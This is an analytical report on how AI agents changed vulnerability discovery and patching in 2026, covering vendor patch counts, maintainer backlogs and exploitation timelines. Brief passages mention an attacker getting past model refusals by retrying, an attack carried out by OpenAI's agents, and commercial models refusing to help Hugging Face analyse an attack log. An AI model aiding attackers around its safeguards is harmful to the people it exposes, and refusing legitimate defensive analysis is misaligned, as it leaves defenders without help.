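Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. *Microsoft's massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* (The Record) lists 137 flaws in May 2026, 206 in June, 622 in July and 419 in August. The company's previous record for a whole year was about 1,250. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports 1,413 fixes in October alone and 1,094 in November. By then the total for 2026 had passed 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026).

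Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws, but has attributed relatively few of them to its own agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists 16 Windows flaws, four of them critical, that its engineers found with MDASH. It presents them as part of the May release, but dates the patches for two of them to April. Microsoft named ten more in June. These lists account for about a tenth of the flaws fixed in May and a twentieth of those fixed in June.

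The lists probably leave out much of what AI contributed. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) says that the company found a greater share of May's flaws itself than in earlier months, many of them with AI, and that outside researchers using AI reported others. It gives no percentages. It says most of the new flaws are of well-understood types, even though they were in code Microsoft had already studied closely.

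Microsoft also tested MDASH on flaws it already knew about. The system found all 21 flaws that staff had planted in a private sample program, with no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the program, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. MDASH also rediscovered 27 of 28 past flaws in one part of Windows and all seven in another.

The tests on past flaws may overstate MDASH's ability. Microsoft had designed the agents by studying past flaws and their patches, and it wrote a special add-on for the component with 28 flaws. A score of seven out of seven is also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 60%. Microsoft warns that these results do not predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

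ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting held in mid-May. According to the recording, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in April. Those 231 flaws outnumbered all the flaws Microsoft fixed in all its products in May. The model had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws in other popular products, and most of those had not yet been fixed. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, start on the important ones in August and then move on to about 300 moderate ones.

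Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, told the meeting that the flaws were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", and that attackers could exploit many of them. This fits Microsoft's public statement about well-understood types of flaw. ProPublica's account is valuable because the managers were not speaking for publication, but it covers only the first weeks. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica how many of the flaws it had since fixed.

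Google reports a similar jump for its Chrome browser. It fixed 1,072 security flaws in two releases in June 2026, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 releases over two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). That is an average of 536 per release, up from 45. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to find flaws, sort them and write patches. People or older tools probably found some of the 1,072 flaws.

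These totals don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. When Microsoft released its November patches, it knew of attacks on just one of the 1,094 flaws. Its engineers may have found hundreds of the others before attackers could, or attackers might never have found most of them, in which case repairing them did less good. Which explanation is right depends on Rescorla's *p*, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, and *p* can't be estimated from a count of patches.

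In at least one case, attackers seem to have known about the same flaw as defenders. According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google said in 2025 that its agent Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had thwarted efforts to exploit it. One case doesn't show how often the two sides find the same flaws.

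### Open-source software

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

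Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had patched, or who had rated their severity. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and the model overrated severity as often as it did in the sample that outside firms checked, about 6,200 of the flaws would be as severe as rated.

The figures for open-source software are much more complete, because Anthropic searches that code itself and tracks what happens to each finding. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what Mythos Preview and its other models have found, with these totals for November 2, 2026:

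| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the agents' false-alarm rate seems low. But the 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only one finding in six, and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rest could contain more false alarms or trivial flaws.

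Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In May, Anthropic said patches were few partly because the process was at an early stage, but time alone has not solved the problem. The company also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

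Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the reported total of findings fell between October and November because many were duplicates. Agents that work separately can describe the same flaw in different ways, and a firm may not notice the duplication until a programmer tries to fix the flaw a second time.

In May VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, complained that readers of an earlier version of the dashboard could not easily match entries to public records or see how Anthropic had calculated severity. It also said the rules for publishing details had too many exceptions. Anthropic now lists public identifiers and severity ratings for the flaws it has revealed. In May only 1,596 of 23,019 suspected flaws had reached maintainers. The number reported has since tripled, but the number of unreported suspected flaws has also grown, from about 21,400 to 32,900.

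### Agents for other firms' code

AI companies also sell agents that search and repair their customers' code. In October 2025, OpenAI announced one called Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5. The company renamed it Codex Security on March 6, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. In 30 days of testing, it scanned more than 1.2 million changes to customers' code and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is about one critical finding for every 1,500 changes.

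Those are the agent's own findings, and the counts don't show how many were real or how many the customers fixed. The Decoder reports that Codex Security tests suspected flaws in isolation and that OpenAI cut false alarms by more than half during the trial. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether the remaining false alarms were rare. OpenAI has also reported flaws to open-source projects, and 14 of them had received public identifiers by March.

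Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender is designed to find flaws in code and fix them. Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced it in *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities*, partly because they expected AI to find more flaws than people could fix alone. It had submitted 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (2025). In July 2026, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel announced a trial version for Google's cloud customers in *Now in preview* (2026).

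Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Security, produced the best evidence that owners can repair flaws quickly. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the difference arose because companies were fixing their own code, while the open-source reports went to outside maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic doesn't break down the customers' flaws by severity, so they may also have been easier to repair.

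### What the counts have in common

| Programme | Suspected | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-source software, to November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
| Glasswing partners, first month | More than 10,000 high or critical, with confirmation unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | Not reported | 271 | 271 |
| Google Chrome, June 2026, all methods | Not reported | 1,072 | 1,072 |
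| CodeMender, to October 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 72 patches submitted |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, 30 days | 11,353 high or critical | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft's MDASH, named Windows flaws, May and June 2026 | Not reported | 26 | 26 |

Firms that repair their own products mostly publish the number of flaws they fixed, which makes their success rate look like 100%. ProPublica's account of Microsoft shows how many confirmed flaws such a total can omit. Companies that search other people's code tend to publish the number of suspected flaws. This makes their agents look productive, but other people still have to do most of the work, which is confirming and fixing the flaws. Only Anthropic's open-source figures in the table cover all three stages.

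The firms publish even less about cost. A software maker pays for the models, the isolated machines and the staff, and results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggested that staff could cost far more than models when people have to check patches. Mozilla needed more than 100 contributors for 423 fixes. A browser maker with an established security team can afford that. The company that makes the dental appointment software might have only three programmers, and a hundred confirmed flaws could stop their other work for months.

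### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic said in May that it had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from using such models to cause severe harm. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so it started Project Glasswing to give the makers of the most important software time to fix their code first. It planned to release similar models more widely once it had developed better safeguards.

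Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows what such a head start could achieve. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 300, and the defenders repair all of theirs, the attackers are left with an average of 210 they can still use. If the head start lets defenders find and repair 600 by the time attackers have found 300, the attackers are left with only 120. But if the defenders repair just 12% of their 600, the rate among the open-source reports, the attackers are left with 278, more than if the defenders had no head start but repaired everything they found.

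At the May meeting, Microsoft managers told the roughly 50 full-time employees with access to Mythos Preview to find and repair as many flaws as they could by May 31, when the managers expected the rest of the world to catch up. Late in June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the head start would begin to shrink within months. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was completing every run on AISI's hardened network, so at least one other company had caught up.

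Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in a few months, but Microsoft could not finish fixing SharePoint in that time. The head start is most valuable to firms that can release patches quickly and deliver them to customers automatically.

Access to source code may also give owners less of an advantage than they assume. At the Microsoft meeting, one employee took comfort that attackers didn't have the company's code to search. Colleagues replied that hackers had obtained parts of it over the years, though perhaps not the latest version. Microsoft later said it designs its security assuming that determined attackers may get hold of code.

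Choosing partners leaves most software makers out. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations and announced in June that it would add about 150 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A small company that makes software for dentists is unlikely to be among them, even though a flaw in its product could expose thousands of patients. If the strongest agents find ten times as many flaws as the weaker ones the company can buy, it will fall further behind large competitors, and attackers will have more reason to target its customers.

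Volunteers complain instead that Anthropic, while saving them the work of searching their code, sends them thousands of reports. Maintainers without access to the model have to handle these reports without its help. Anthropic has tried to help by offering support for open-source maintainers and working with the Open Source Security Foundation on processing reports. OpenAI invites maintainers to apply for access to Codex Security.

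Most small firms use software that larger companies make, so they benefit when Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw, provided they install the patch. Small software makers can also find many flaws in their own code with models that anyone can buy. Mozilla found many previously unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 before it had Mythos Preview, and Microsoft used generally available models for its original score of 88% on CyberGym. Mozilla advises other projects to start with simple instructions and any modern model.

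These replies work better for a company with a security specialist than for one without, and they are no use to a firm whose chosen model refuses to help.

### Refusals and open-weight models

Hugging Face ran into that problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the log of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Records of an attack contain much the same material as a request for help with one, so a model given only the text may be unable to tell a victim from an intruder. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model, which it could run without another company's approval.

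Anthropic has a programme that lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions. This could prevent such refusals for firms that apply in advance, but a firm that first needs help during an intrusion may not have time to prove who it is.

Anthropic objects to releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, because it says this would make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. The objection is strongest for open-weight models of that capability, because anyone who downloads one can run it without supervision and train it to stop refusing requests, and its maker can't take it back if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Weaker open-weight models are less of a problem by this argument, and they may still be good enough to analyse a log.

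Supporters of open-weight models can reply that refusals hinder defenders more than they hinder attackers. The Aur0ra hacker got past almost every refusal by trying again, and other attackers used stolen accounts. An honest security team has no stolen accounts, and during an emergency it may give up on a model that refuses twice. With an open-weight model, the team can also keep passwords, customers' data and unpublished code on its own machines. Volunteers can use such a model without paying for each search or waiting for a company to grant access.

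However, the makers of closed models can sometimes catch attackers who use them, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign and the French-speaking activist. Keeping a model closed therefore has some value even when refusals fail to stop an attack, though other organisations can benefit only if the maker notices the misuse and tells them.

The disagreement is partly about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In the test on 300 servers, the best open-weight model and the best closed one could both exploit many old flaws, so keeping the closed model from the public would do little to protect a firm that had not patched them. Restricting access is easier to justify for models that can find many new flaws, because a delay gives software makers a chance to repair them before attackers can search for them cheaply.

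## Whether patches arrive before attacks

After Microsoft or Mozilla finishes a patch, customers remain at risk until they install it. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first known attack on an exploited flaw came an average of seven days before the patch. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. The two figures cover different flaws and use different kinds of average, so their sum doesn't show how long a typical organisation is exposed.

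### The time to exploit

Mandiant takes flaws that attackers have used and averages the time from each patch to the first known attack, with zero-days counting as negative.

| Flaws from | Average time to exploit | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 days | Not reported |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | Not reported |
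| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | Not reported |

The figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, those for 2023 from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* charts the same series and describes the negative values as medians, but Mandiant calls its figure a mean. A few slow cases can greatly raise a mean. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 20, 5 and 2 days before their patches, and two others 10 and 177 days after. The mean is 32 days, but the median is −2. If the slowest case had taken 42 days instead of 177, the mean would be 5 and the median would still be −2.

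In 2020, the mean time from patch to exploitation was 44 days, but more than 60% of exploited flaws were already zero-days. The median must therefore have been negative, meaning that the typical exploited flaw was attacked before its patch came out. Part of the later fall in the mean probably came from flaws that attackers had been slow to exploit, because by 2023 they were using nearly all the known flaws in Mandiant's sample within six months of the patch.

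Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the same gap between the median and the mean. The median time for a serious flaw to reach the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

A negative average also depends on how quickly makers release patches, as well as on the attackers' speed. If a maker takes 30 days to patch a flaw that is already under attack, the time to exploit is −30 days or lower. If the maker took only five days, it could be −5 for the same attack. Better detection can also lower the average, because investigators find more zero-days and trace attacks further back. According to an early study on Google Cloud's site, the date of the first attack is often not public, which adds to the uncertainty.

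Attackers never use most flaws, so none of these figures describes a typical one. Rapid7 found confirmed attacks on about 0.8% of the flaws it counted in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

### Zero-days in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2025 total averages 7.5 a month. Otto reports that the monthly rate rose to 11 earlier in 2026, and that August had 22.

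If zero-days arrived independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance about once in 37 years. But attackers often combine flaws, as they did in late August with two zero-days in the printer-management program PaperCut, so such a month is more likely than this calculation suggests. One month is also too little data to establish a new rate.

In September, Google attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers' quick use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", according to The Record. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days made up 99 of the 141, or 70%, counting 11 a month for seven months and 22 in the other month. In 2025 they made up 90 of the 127, or 71%. These percentages are rough because Google may have used different rules to count zero-days and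 total exploited flaws, but they suggest that attacks on zero-days and on known flaws grew at about the same rate.

Owners facing a zero-day attack have to notice the intruder or limit what the intruder can reach. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so. Some attackers specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Help Net Security reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

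### Attacks that follow a patch

Time to exploit measures only when the first attack happens, and many victims of a zero-day are attacked later. At least two groups exploited a SharePoint flaw in 2025 before Microsoft released its patch in late July, and three more did so afterwards. The PaperCut flaws also count as zero-days, but the campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began four days after the flaws became public.

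Language models have made it faster to work out an exploit from a patch. Riley reports that security researchers used the models to produce working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure.

A defender's agent can start the same race between patching and attack by finding a flaw. In early 2026, an agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more within seven days. The discovery made customers safer only if they patched within that week.

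However, more exploits do not always lead to more attacks. On October 21, 2026, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and AI had probably written them. They would have wasted the time of attackers who downloaded them and of security teams checking whether their own systems were at risk. But attackers need only one exploit that works, and an agent can sort through hundreds at a lower cost than a person can.

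Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks. Mandiant's analysts thought the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target mattered more than whether an exploit was public. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment add-on, but took much longer to use a more complicated one in Fortinet's software, even though it was publicized immediately. If agents make complicated attacks easier, owners will have less time to patch flaws like Fortinet's.

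### The time to patch

Verizon's figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws on the US government's list. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* quotes them from Verizon's report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives further results from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Qualys counts "instances", each of which seems to be one flaw on one machine.

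| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Flaws fully patched (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to patch (Verizon) | 11 | 16 |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it (Qualys) | 9 days | 9 days |

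The medians of 43 and nine days can both be right. If an office patches nine of its ten computers on day nine and the last one on day 43, the typical computer took nine days but the office took 43. The nine-day figure leaves out instances that nobody has closed, and Abbasi reports that about 9% stay open for the long term. The 43-day figure probably leaves out unpatched flaws too, because organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws, and including the other 74% would make the median much longer.

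The Center for Internet Security has described Verizon's 43 days as a mean, but Verizon calls it a median. A third figure, 54.8 days for 2025, comes from the testing company Edgescan and covers serious flaws in web applications. xm4ch1ne charts Edgescan's series against Mandiant's and concludes that attackers overtook defenders around 2020. The crossing point means little, because Mandiant counts only flaws that attackers used and most of the flaws in Edgescan's series were probably never attacked. The chart's values for 2026 are projections.

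As CPO Magazine points out, the AI developments of 2026 can't have caused the slower patching, because the period Verizon studied ended in October 2025. Organisations were already falling behind on patching before software makers began releasing hundreds of extra patches a month.

### One flaw and three hotels

Suppose a gang begins to exploit a flaw in hotel booking software on March 3, and the company that sells the software doesn't know about the flaw. The company notices the attacks and releases a patch on March 10, so the time to exploit is −7 days.

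| Hotel | Flaw removed | Days exposed to attack | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates itself | March 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Staff take 43 days | April 22 | 50 | 43 |
| Unsupported check-in kiosk | September 10, when staff unplug it | 191 | 184 |

If the company had written the patch instantly, each hotel would have been exposed for seven fewer days. Those seven days are most of the first hotel's exposure but only 14% of the second's. Finding the flaw before the software went on sale would have protected all three hotels.

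The later days may also be more dangerous, because more gangs may be using the flaw by then. If one gang knows about it on March 3 and six are using it by March 17, the second hotel spends five weeks exposed to all six. With the BeyondTrust flaw, six gangs were using it within a week.

### Too many reports for the maintainers

Much open-source software relies on volunteers to write its patches. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 he complained that people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports submitted that year described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report, the team spends more than 60 person-hours for every real flaw it finds.

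Curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, also closed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes both closures to the backlog of reports. Ending the payments discourages people from submitting guesses, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look, and someone who finds a real flaw may be more tempted to sell it elsewhere.

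Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in the spring of 2026 that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Correct reports take more work than false ones because, after checking them, maintainers must also write, test and release a patch. Better agents may therefore give maintainers more work per report.

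The total number of published flaws has also risen quickly. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. According to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, part of this increase may come from better record-keeping, because more organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws. A handful of firms, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the disclosures.

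No organisation uses all the affected software, but each has to work out which flaws apply to it. Severity ratings help, but an organisation that patched only the critical flaws would leave most of the attacked ones open. Zero Day Clock finds that critical flaws are the most likely to be attacked, but that 61% of the flaws attackers used had lower ratings, because lower-rated flaws are far more common.

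### Failed patches and equipment that nobody can update

Some patches don't remove the flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 16% of the winner's patches were wrong. People write faulty patches too. In July 2025, several groups exploited a SharePoint flaw that let them get around a patch Microsoft had released earlier that month.

A patch that doesn't fix the flaw can leave a customer worse off than a late patch. It shows attackers where to look, while the customer records the flaw as fixed and stops paying attention to it. Statistics on the time to patch also miss this problem, since they usually count a flaw as closed once the patch is installed. If an agent patches 100 flaws in an afternoon and 16 of the patches are wrong, the average repair time will look excellent even though 16 flaws are still open.

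Network equipment can stay vulnerable even when a working patch exists. Routers, firewalls and remote-access devices often have to run without interruption, so owners put off updates that require a restart. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that many organisations have no record of some of these devices, which also can't run ordinary security software. In one family of intrusions that used such equipment, the attackers stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intrusion, they could no longer see how the attackers had got in.

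Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in these internet-facing devices over the year covered by Verizon's 2025 report, according to SecurityWeek. About 20 of the 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026 (14%) were in such devices. Agents can find more flaws in a router, but if its maker no longer supports it, the owner has to replace it or take it off the internet.

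### Attempts to speed up patching

Automatic updates have the clearest record of speeding up patching. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common programs on 8.4 million computers. When exploits appeared, typically at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Patches reached users significantly faster when programs updated themselves. In Lohn and Jackson's model, installing patches faster helped about twice as much as writing them faster.

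The drawback of automatic updates is that a bad one reaches everyone at once. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital may reasonably want to test a patch before installing it, especially if an agent wrote it. Releasing updates to a small group first reduces this risk but leaves other customers exposed to attacks for longer.

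Governments can also set deadlines. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has required federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on its list within a set time, usually two or three weeks. Bitsight, which scans organisations' systems from outside, found in 2024 that organisations fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast as other flaws, partly because the listed flaws were more dangerous to begin with. CISA has shortened the deadline in urgent cases, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to patch a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler equipment. Zero Day Clock recorded attackers still trying to exploit that flaw in the first week of September 2026, along with others dating back to 2017. Attackers presumably keep trying because some owners outside the government, who face no such deadline, still haven't patched.

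Some organisations patch a flaw before it reaches CISA's list. Abbasi reports that Qualys's customers patched 63.7 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But total instances grew by 78%, so the share patched before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Deadlines for software makers seem to work when the number of reports is manageable. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and waits before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that it reported between 2019 and 2021, and the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52. Most of these reports went to large companies with paid security teams. A volunteer who receives 100 valid reports at once could miss the deadline on many of them, and publishing the details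 on day 90 would then help attackers. Waiting longer is also risky if an attacker's agent can find the same flaw.

Paying for more maintainers addresses that shortage directly. In March 2026, a group of AI and cloud companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation. That would pay about 80 engineers for a year at $150,000 each. The results are hard to see so far, since by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

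AI-written patches have worked best when a company repairs its own code, as Anthropic's customers did. But in the hotel example, faster patch-writing could have saved the second hotel only seven of its 50 days. Agents would help more there if they could also test the patch on the hotel's own set-up and install it safely.

### A temporary backlog or a permanent load

Optimists think agents are uncovering mistakes that built up over decades, and that discoveries will slow once developers have fixed them. Mozilla's engineers have argued that flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The very old flaws they found in Firefox support this argument, because each can be discovered only once.

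Abbasi thinks the problem is structural. The number of vulnerability instances in Qualys's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Verizon's report suggests the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that waits for human approval. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools won't close the gap, and that organisations need to automate repairs.

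Qualys sells products for that purpose, and its data only partly support the conclusion. The share of instances still open after 28 days fell from about 45% at the start of the period to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025, so the supposed limit has not been constant. Organisations closed about 59% more instances within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, but they fell behind because the number of instances grew by 78%. Some of that growth may reflect more customers or more machines, because the number of listed flaws facing Verizon's median organisation rose by only 45%.

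The Center for Internet Security is also pessimistic. It says reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them stays flat, and compares this to stagflation, in which prices rise but output stagnates. Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws to keep growing in the short to medium term, which is compatible with either view.

The outcome depends on whether developers can repair flaws faster than they create them. Suppose agents find 1,000 old flaws in a program at once, its developers can fix 50 a month, and their new code adds five a month. The backlog shrinks by 45 a month and disappears after about 22 months, though customers face extra patches throughout that time. If the developers start using coding agents to write far more software and add 60 flaws a month, the backlog grows by ten a month and never clears.

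Microsoft's monthly totals have gone up and down too much to settle the question. The age of the flaws would be better evidence. If most of the flaws found in 2027 are in code written before 2025, developers are still working through the backlog, but if most are in newer code, developers are adding to it.
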